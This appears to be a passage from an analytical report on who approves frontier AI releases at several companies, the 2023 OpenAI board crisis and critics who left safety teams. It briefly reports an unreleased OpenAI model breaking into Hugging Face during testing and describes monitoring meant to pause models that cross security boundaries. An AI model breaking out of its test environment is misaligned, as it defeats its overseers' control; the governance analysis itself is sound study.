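None of these powers lets the trust hold back a particular model. Risk Reports come out on their own schedule, so customers may already be using the models a report covers when the trust has to approve it. If the trust rejected Anthropic's argument about competitors, the company would presumably have to find another argument or change its safeguards. The trust's greatest power over a launch is indirect, through the directors it appoints, who can dismiss the chief executive.

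The RSO also influences how closely the company examines a model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic decided that a comprehensive capability assessment was unnecessary because the model was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones. The RSO oversaw that decision, and the company still ran automated tests and compared the model with its predecessors. The decision may have been reasonable, but it shows that a judgement made well before the release decision can determine how much evidence the decision-makers see.

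### Companies that leave the decision-maker unclear

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve a plan for responding. This gives them more power than a right to advise would. The Future of Life Institute, using the February 2025 version of DeepMind's framework, lists three examples of these bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Because these are only examples, the company can choose which council approves a plan, and outsiders can't tell who would make the final decision on a release.

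Meta's framework of July 2025 describes a clearer process. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, joined by a multidisciplinary group when needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or halts it. Meta doesn't specify who belongs to the leadership team or name a body that could overrule it.

xAI's August 2025 framework makes access depend on benchmark results, but it doesn't define how the company reaches a decision or identify who makes the judgement after a bad result. As the Future of Life Institute points out, xAI could still release a model when the likely benefits exceed the dangers that a benchmark has revealed. The company assigns individual "risk owners" to reduce particular dangers, but no internal body oversees them.

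Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, staff send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, who make the final decision or delegate it.

The table compares the written rules. Its entries for DeepMind, Meta and xAI show the rules as of late 2025, and its entry on who decides at Anthropic comes from version 2.2.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse | Can a safety body stop a release alone? |
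|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board | The SAG can't. The SSC shares the authority to delay with the full board. |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and RSO | Board, through its general authority | No body can, but the RSO apparently can by refusing approval. |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework works | Unspecified councils approve response plans | Not stated | Unclear |
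| Meta | Research and product teams, sometimes with a wider group | Unnamed leadership team | Not stated | No |
| xAI | No body named | Not stated | Not stated | No such body named |
| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not stated | Only if these officers count as a safety body |

The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, three Chinese developers. Such gaps matter more now because new laws increasingly treat frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out. A regulator that wants to know who approved a dangerous release would learn very little from some of the published frameworks.

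### Who appoints the advisers

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, after which leadership can reappoint or replace them. The chair makes the final decision when the SAG needs one. A chief executive who disliked the SAG's advice could therefore replace its members within a year, or choose a chair with different views, without breaking any rule.

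OpenAI describes the members as leaders from across the company. Most of them probably report, directly or through a manager, to the executive they advise. The framework does not protect members from being removed before their terms end. Members who expect to keep working with the chief executive for years have a reason to save their objections for the most serious cases.

Insiders do have advantages, because they know the models, can question the staff who ran the tests, and may hear about problems that never reach a formal report. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. The SAG can also ask independent experts to evaluate the evidence, but it doesn't have to, and their opinions are only part of what it considers.

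Anthropic's trustees are more independent of executives, because executives can't fill the trust with their own staff. But trustees are further from the work and rely on company briefings. This is perhaps why their right to request an outside review matters more than it first appears, since a review gives them information that Anthropic's executives didn't write.

### Whether the board hears about rejected advice

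The framework doesn't require OpenAI's leadership to tell the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when it rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A record should exist, because the company documents the SAG's reasoning, and the SSC can demand to see it. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. An employee who noticed that leadership had overruled the SAG could report a suspected breach, though there may be no breach if leadership is allowed to overrule it.

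OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but not what its Safety Advisory Group recommended. Someone reading an announcement couldn't tell whether the group had supported the release, opposed it or asked for more testing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, does not close this gap. It requires OpenAI to present any material change in its text to the SSC and to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It does not require OpenAI to present rejected safety advice, and it refers readers back to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. The directors may therefore not hear about a decision to overrule the SAG.

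One remedy is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the procedures for managing risk are adequate. That person could check whether executives had followed the SAG's advice. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's audit provisions mainly concerned security controls, and that Meta and xAI had none.

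Timing also limits the board's power. OpenAI's framework sets no waiting period between leadership's decision and the release, so the committee might have to reverse a launch that has already happened. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), OpenAI can't take them back, so the committee's power to reverse that kind of release is useful only before it happens.

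### Sign-off for training and internal use

Rules on public release can't prevent harm that a model does before it is released. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing.

In 2023, OpenAI said it would evaluate its frontier models during training each time their "effective compute" doubled. This measure combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently the company uses it. The 2025 framework has no fixed interval. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI chooses a suitable point during development to test it. This could avoid a lot of pointless testing, but someone has to suspect a problem first. The framework doesn't require the SAG or leadership to approve the start of an ordinary training run.

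The framework gives more attention to internal use. It covers AI agents that only employees use if the agents substantially advance what such systems can do. A model at the High level in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use.

At the Critical level, the rules apply to development itself. OpenAI gives detailed examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical, and wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It then classified Astra as Critical, apparently before finishing the update. Its leaders had to decide whether Astra's safeguards met a standard that the published framework hadn't described.

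In August 2026, OpenAI gave staff below the chief executive a more immediate way to stop work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it introduced automated monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and all use of Astra with tools.

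Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. When the SAG is uncertain about a release, by contrast, it can ask for more tests, but leadership can go ahead without waiting for them. The monitoring rule stops only a particular activity, not a whole programme, and leadership can presumably restart the work afterwards. But it shows that OpenAI is willing to let staff interrupt expensive research without asking the chief executive first. The November requirement for a safety review between stages goes further in one respect, because employees can't start using a new model until it passes the review.

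Anthropic's 2025 policy applied the same approval rule to training and deployment, so the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had a part in approving both. Under the European code, companies should likewise decide whether risks are acceptable before they develop, release or use a model.

### The case for leaving the decision with an executive

There are good reasons to give one executive the final decision on a release rather than give a safety body a veto. The SAG considers severe harm in a few areas, but a release can also have benefits, including for safety. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help people fix them. Someone has to compare these benefits with the risks and with the company's other obligations, which the SAG's remit doesn't equip it to do.

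The chief executive also controls the resources. Appendix B requires leadership to fund the safeguards as well as decide on the release. If the SAG could block a model but couldn't assign engineers to fix it, the SAG and leadership might each wait for the other to act. An executive who wants the model released has a strong reason to fund the missing safeguard.

Clear responsibility is another advantage. If a chief executive approves a release and it goes badly, the board knows whom to blame. If the SAG had a veto, it would share the responsibility, and the chief executive could point to its approval. One person can also act quickly, including to stop something. The framework has a fast track for sudden risks, where the SAG's chair works directly with leadership.

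A veto could also weaken the advice. Leadership appoints the SAG, and it would have more reason to choose agreeable members if they could block a launch. An advisory group can be blunt because its advice isn't binding, but staff might describe risks more cautiously if their words automatically cost the company months of revenue. Holden Karnofsky has a similar worry that strict commitments create pressure to understate what a model can do.

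These arguments are fairly strong, but they justify less than OpenAI's framework allows. The chief executive is likely to be under more commercial pressure to release than anyone else in the company, so the arrangement is safe only if someone else checks the decision. Blame after a disaster is a poor substitute for that check when the possible harm includes thousands of deaths. The argument from clear responsibility also depends on the board knowing what advice the executive received. Otherwise, directors can't tell a careful decision to accept a small risk from a decision to ignore a warning.

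Anthropic's arrangement addresses part of this objection, since two executives must agree and, at least under version 2.2, the board heard about the decision before the release. OpenAI could address most of it and still keep a single decision-maker by requiring leadership to notify the SSC before launch whenever it rejects the SAG's advice.

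## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis as a test of formal authority

Directors who learn that leadership has rejected a safety warning still need the power to respond. In November 2023, OpenAI's board took the strongest action available to it and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were set to leave the board. The episode shows that a board can have clear legal authority and still have to reverse its decision. It is weaker evidence than it looks that safety documents can't restrain a chief executive, though people often treat it as proof.

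### The board's legal position

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the commercial company that built and sold the models. When it announced Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Its 2018 charter put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of returns to investors. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and provided the computing power for OpenAI's models, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. But Microsoft had no vote on the board in November 2023.

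Much of what outsiders know about the crisis comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left the board in 2018 and now runs a competitor. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reported that Tasha McCauley, a director in 2023, testified that "our mandate was to be able to oversee the for-profit underneath us".

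Choosing the chief executive was central to that mandate. David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, said that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board. He added that a board may properly fire one who isn't advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo did not. The three outsiders needed an insider's vote for a majority, and they got Sutskever's. Their majority was fragile because Sutskever worked every day with the people most likely to object.

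### From dismissal to return

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. According to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, he testified that he had prepared a memo for the board on Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and on how Altman set executives against one another. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, from October 2025, he confirmed that the memo was 52 pages long and that he had sent it to the independent directors.

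On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was leaving. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had hindered their "ability to exercise [their] responsibilities" (quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). The statement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his place on the board and quit as president that day.

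The board's plan failed over the weekend. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge, moved to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. They also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed those talks at trial and said he was "not excited" about them.

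By Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who left with him. More than 750 employees, nearly the entire staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the board's actions.

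On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman didn't get his seat back until March 2024.

### What the board heard about safety approvals

Three disputes from before the dismissal involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed releases. They are the part of the crisis most closely related to safety documents, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

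The best evidence is Murati's, because she gave it under oath. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then head of the legal department, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that the New Yorker, not Murati's testimony, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

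Murati called the gap between the two men's accounts a "misalignment", so it may have been a misunderstanding, although her "no" suggests she didn't think so. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer told the court that a board can't accept such conduct, but his answer assumed that Molo's facts were right. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misreported legal advice, but it doesn't by itself establish that the model was released without a review.

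Another dispute concerns what Altman told the directors. In winter 2022, he reportedly said that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. This press reconstruction deserves less weight than testimony. If it is accurate, though, it matters more than Murati's story to whether safety documents bind leaders, because the directors were relying on the chief executive to tell them whether a safety body had approved his company's products, and he gave them the wrong answer. It is unclear from this account whether OpenAI released the two unapproved enhancements.

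The remaining dispute is about a test in India. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out early signs that Microsoft tried its Bing chatbot there in late 2022, and Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* described them. A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 gave a fuller account, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that Microsoft had given Indian users access to GPT-4 without the DSB's clearance and that OpenAI had advised against the test.

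On this account, Microsoft ignored the DSB, not Altman. The complaint against Altman is that he failed to tell OpenAI's directors about it. The case still reflects poorly on the DSB, because Microsoft could already run the model and was able to test it on the public without the approval that both companies had agreed to seek.

The directors also complained about releases more generally. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened without any communication with it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't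 a neutral witness, but Toner and McCauley gave similar accounts.

The directors might not have learned much about danger even from accurate DSB reports. Toner said the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's live coverage of the trial for The Verge. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear way to test them for safety.

### Altman's answers and the verdict

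Former directors testified that they had removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). One of them said his deception had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026).

Altman rejected that description of himself, but not in much detail. Asked whether he was honest, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes when Molo questioned the wording. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that when Molo asked him about statements from Murati and other former colleagues, he repeatedly said he hadn't seen their testimony. He agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive. These replies neither confirm nor rebut Murati's account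 of the legal advice.

Altman's defenders can point out that several witnesses had interests in the matter. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute they were describing. But Sutskever also told the court that he held about $7 billion in OpenAI shares, which gave him a reason not to damage the company. OpenAI argued throughout that Musk had sued to hurt a competitor.

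The court never ruled on the merits of Musk's lawsuit, so the case did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

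The judge had also told the lawyers beforehand that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Evidence about the DSB came in mainly because it was relevant to Altman's honesty. Neither side needed to establish what the DSB's rules required or whether anyone had broken them.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board had already commissioned its own inquiry. After interviewing several law firms, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The company published only a summary when the review ended in March 2024.

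According to that summary from OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of worry about "product safety or security", how fast the company was moving, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. Taylor also told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024).

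There are two reasons to be cautious about the summary. Outsiders can't check it against the full report, and Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, which a finding that he had to leave would have undone. But WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, which makes it harder to dismiss the directors' complaint as invented.

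WilmerHale's finding on safety is compatible with the stories about the DSB, because a director can be alarmed that the chief executive misreported a safety approval without believing that the product was dangerous. McCauley described the problem as one of information when she testified that the board's primary way of overseeing the company was "being called into question". But concerns about information and safety are hard to separate, because the directors wanted accurate information partly so that they could judge safety. Sutskever also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI (AI about as capable as people across most work).

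The summary rules out the explanation that the board fired Altman to stop a dangerous launch, but safety may still have been one of the subjects on which the directors had stopped trusting him.

### Whether the crisis proved safety documents powerless

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the board crisis, so the directors could not have enforced it then. This timing weakens the common inference that if the board couldn't remove Altman, no document could have restrained him.

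The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The dispute was over who should run the company. No model was waiting for approval that day, and the board didn't order anyone to delay a launch.

Someone who holds the stronger view could fairly reply that the charter was a safety document of a kind and that the crisis did test it. The charter put the mission first, and the directors who acted in its name lost to people with large financial interests in the company. But the charter was too general to have decided the matter. Altman's supporters could say that a stable OpenAI under Altman served the mission better than a collapsing one without him, and a general statement of purpose could not have settled that disagreement.

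The DSB disputes support the sceptics more strongly, because the companies had an actual approval procedure. If the accounts are right, Microsoft bypassed it once, and Altman gave wrong information about it to the directors and to Murati on separate occasions. This is evidence that informal, unpublished sign-off was weak at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. It is also the best reason to care whether directors now receive safety advice directly.

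### Legal and practical authority

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale confirmed, which meant that others had to accept the decision as valid. But they lacked the practical authority to get people to carry it out, because the company would not keep working without him. Nobody needed to persuade a court to overturn the vote.

Most of OpenAI's value lay in things the directors didn't control. Researchers could resign, and Microsoft provided the computers. An employee who quit alone would have lost a job and perhaps valuable shares, with little effect on the board. Nadella's offer meant that everyone could leave together for a company that already had the hardware. Each signature on the staff letter made it safer for the next person to sign and made the threat to leave more believable.

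The employees planned to continue their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say over it. Holding out could therefore have lost the directors their influence without slowing the work. A nonprofit board might otherwise hold out longer than an ordinary one, because it doesn't owe investors a return and could in theory prefer that the company fail rather than abandon the mission.

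Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati had criticised Altman to directors, yet she told the court that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Some employees signed to prevent the company's collapse, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many thought the board was wrong about Altman.

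The directors' legal authority still gave them some leverage. Altman needed their agreement to return, and during the negotiations he accepted an outside review and a board without him or Brockman. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, remained a director. These were real concessions, though the most visible one ended in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board.

OpenAI's board has since gained lesser powers, such as the power to delay a release. Ordering a two-month delay is much less drastic than dismissing the chief executive. Few employees would resign over it, and Microsoft would have little reason to offer jobs to the whole company. The failure of 2023 therefore doesn't show that an order to delay would fail. But if a chief executive ignored the order, the board's remaining remedy inside the company would be dismissal, which was reversed in 2023. A chief executive who expects to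 survive a dismissal can argue harder against a delay.

### Whether a better prepared board could have won

WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving him a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

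The directors also made little use of the evidence they had. Sutskever's memo was 52 pages long, but the board gave employees and investors only a short statement with no examples. After Murati took over as interim chief executive, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. According to Toner's testimony, Murati had supplied some of the documents behind the decision, so the board was losing the support of someone who already shared many of its concerns. Sutskever, whose vote had given the board its majority, testified that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and didn't at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff.

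Even without new legal powers, a better prepared board could have secured a successor's firm commitment before the vote and had a summary of the evidence ready to publish. It could also have called Nadella early enough to hear his objections and told employees what would happen to their shares.

But warning Microsoft or holding a full inquiry would have given Altman time to organise his supporters, and he had far more of them than the directors did. Publishing the evidence would have exposed colleagues who had spoken in confidence and still worked at the company.

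How much preparation would have helped depends on why people signed the letter. Those who signed because they had heard no good reason for the dismissal, or because they feared a collapse, might have waited if the board had offered a convincing explanation and a credible successor. Those who were loyal to Altman, or who had a lot of money at stake, probably wouldn't have. Campbell and Murati fit the first description, but their two accounts don't establish why most of the more than 750 signatories signed.

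With better preparation, the directors would probably have kept Murati's support for longer, and perhaps Sutskever's too. With both on their side, they might have negotiated an orderly departure for Altman. It seems less likely that they could have won outright while Microsoft was free to hire all of OpenAI's staff. To prevent that, the board would have needed limits on hiring in the partnership agreement or a second supplier of computing power, and a board has to arrange those long before a crisis.

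A published safety framework might help a board persuade employees. When the board said Altman had been "not consistently candid", employees had to trust the directors' judgement of their private dealings with him. If a board could cite a written rule and a documented breach, employees could check the claim. OpenAI's current framework is of limited use here because Appendix B allows the chief executive to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. A future board that objected to such a decision might find no breach to cite, and would again have to rest its case on whether the chief executive had told it the truth.

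## What departing safety staff said and how the companies answered

A board that can't rely on its chief executive's account may still learn the truth from safety staff, who know which requests leadership refused. Since 2024, some of them have spoken publicly, mostly after they resigned or OpenAI dismissed them.

Some of the departing staff's claims are about authority, such as that executives overruled their advice or refused them resources. Others are about a company's culture or the danger of AI itself. A researcher could be right about that danger without having seen an executive ignore a rule, so only the claims about authority are direct evidence of whether a safety document binds a company's leaders. The public statements contain fewer of these claims than a reader of the headlines would expect.

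### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment and co-head of its Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He was in a position to know what his team had asked for and what it got. He wrote that he had disagreed with leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

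Leike's famous line about shiny products is mainly a claim about culture. He gave no example of a safety review that leadership had skipped or overruled. His complaint that the team was "struggling for compute" is more useful, because he was saying that leadership held back a resource, which could be checked against the company's own records.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then posted a longer answer on X. They called for rigorous testing and tight feedback at every step, and said it would be fine if meeting their safety bar delayed releases. They didn't address the complaint about computing power. Their remark about delays expresses a preference, which they could change without amending any document.

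Ilya Sutskever, the team's other head, left the same week and wrote that he expected OpenAI to build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". His statement could count as evidence against Leike's account because he had seen much of what Leike had seen, but outsiders soon had a reason to be careful with praise from anyone leaving OpenAI.

That reason was the company's exit paperwork. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The terms also barred them from mentioning the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take such shares away. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it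 would not enforce the terms, which it also removed from its exit papers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, had refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. He could therefore say openly, in a statement Salib quotes, that he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He was judging the leaders and didn't tie that judgement to a particular decision, but his willingness to lose the shares makes it hard to doubt that he meant it.

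In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial, and it pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

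The signatories asked for the right to speak, not for power over releases. But that right could still affect releases, because directors may not learn that safety advice was rejected unless an employee is willing to tell them.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its work to other departments. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, according to the newsletter Obsolete. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, which suggests he wasn't describing a dispute with them. He did disagree with Altman about China, favouring cooperation on safety over competition.

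He made a narrower claim about authority, giving limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving, so OpenAI did restrain a safety researcher in this respect. The company said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

### How OpenAI rearranged its safety teams

OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams both ended in 2024, within days or weeks of their leaders' departures. The Preparedness team, which the company set up to assess catastrophic risks under its safety framework, has a more complicated history.

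In July 2024 OpenAI moved the head of its preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then left the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that it had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years.

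Two anonymous former employees described the effects to Obsolete. One said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This claim about authority is serious if true, but it comes without an example. The other said that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or whose job that was. An employee in that position can't notice or report a broken promise, so company-wide channels for reporting breaches would do little to help.

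In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

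According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams have taken over particular risks. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying AI that improves itself. The accounts differ on whether what remains still counts as a team.

The name matters less for authority than who can object. A researcher inside the team that builds a model may spot a problem earlier, and can get it fixed without sending a report to another department. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But the researcher inside the model team may also answer to a manager who has promised to finish the model by a set date. And when several people split the risks, it is less obvious who is responsible for saying that the overall danger is too high.

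The framework gives that job to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so breaking up Preparedness would not formally remove a check. But the SAG could see weaker evidence if nobody outside the product teams prepares it. The reorganisation didn't stop OpenAI from slowing its next model over cyber risks shortly afterwards, in August. The company hasn't said who made that decision.

### Anthropic's critics, inside and out

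Until 2026 few people had left Anthropic with public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned that February. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which follows the Wall Street Journal, refers to him as a safety researcher who left to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril. His warning covered several crises besides AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, at Anthropic and elsewhere, to let their values govern their actions. He came close to saying that other pressures took priority over safety inside the company, but he didn't say when, or who had given in to them.

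Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for some months at Anthropic. He was not on a safety team, and his job gave him no obvious way to see how either company approved its models.

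Coxon, who had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Revkin (2026) reproduces his post in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Reporter.gr says that he found Anthropic's efforts sincere. He objected that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

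If Coxon's post is right, executives and safety staff at Anthropic mostly agree about the danger, and the company races anyway because of what it expects competitors to do. The post therefore doesn't support the view that executives overrule their safety staff. A safety framework that depends on competitors' behaviour would permit the company to race for that reason.

Neither company responded to the Associated Press at first. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A few days later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Amodei and Jared Kaplan had already signed a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Coxon therefore probably affected the timing of Amodei's call more than his opinion.

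#### Staff who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon publicly, writing, "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He also thought the company was trying its best.

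Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These statements are valuable because both men had reasons to keep quiet and neither was a departing employee with a grievance. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is also an expert's assessment of his own field. But he didn't say that leadership had refused him anything, and an Anthropic executive could agree with his whole post and still be following the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

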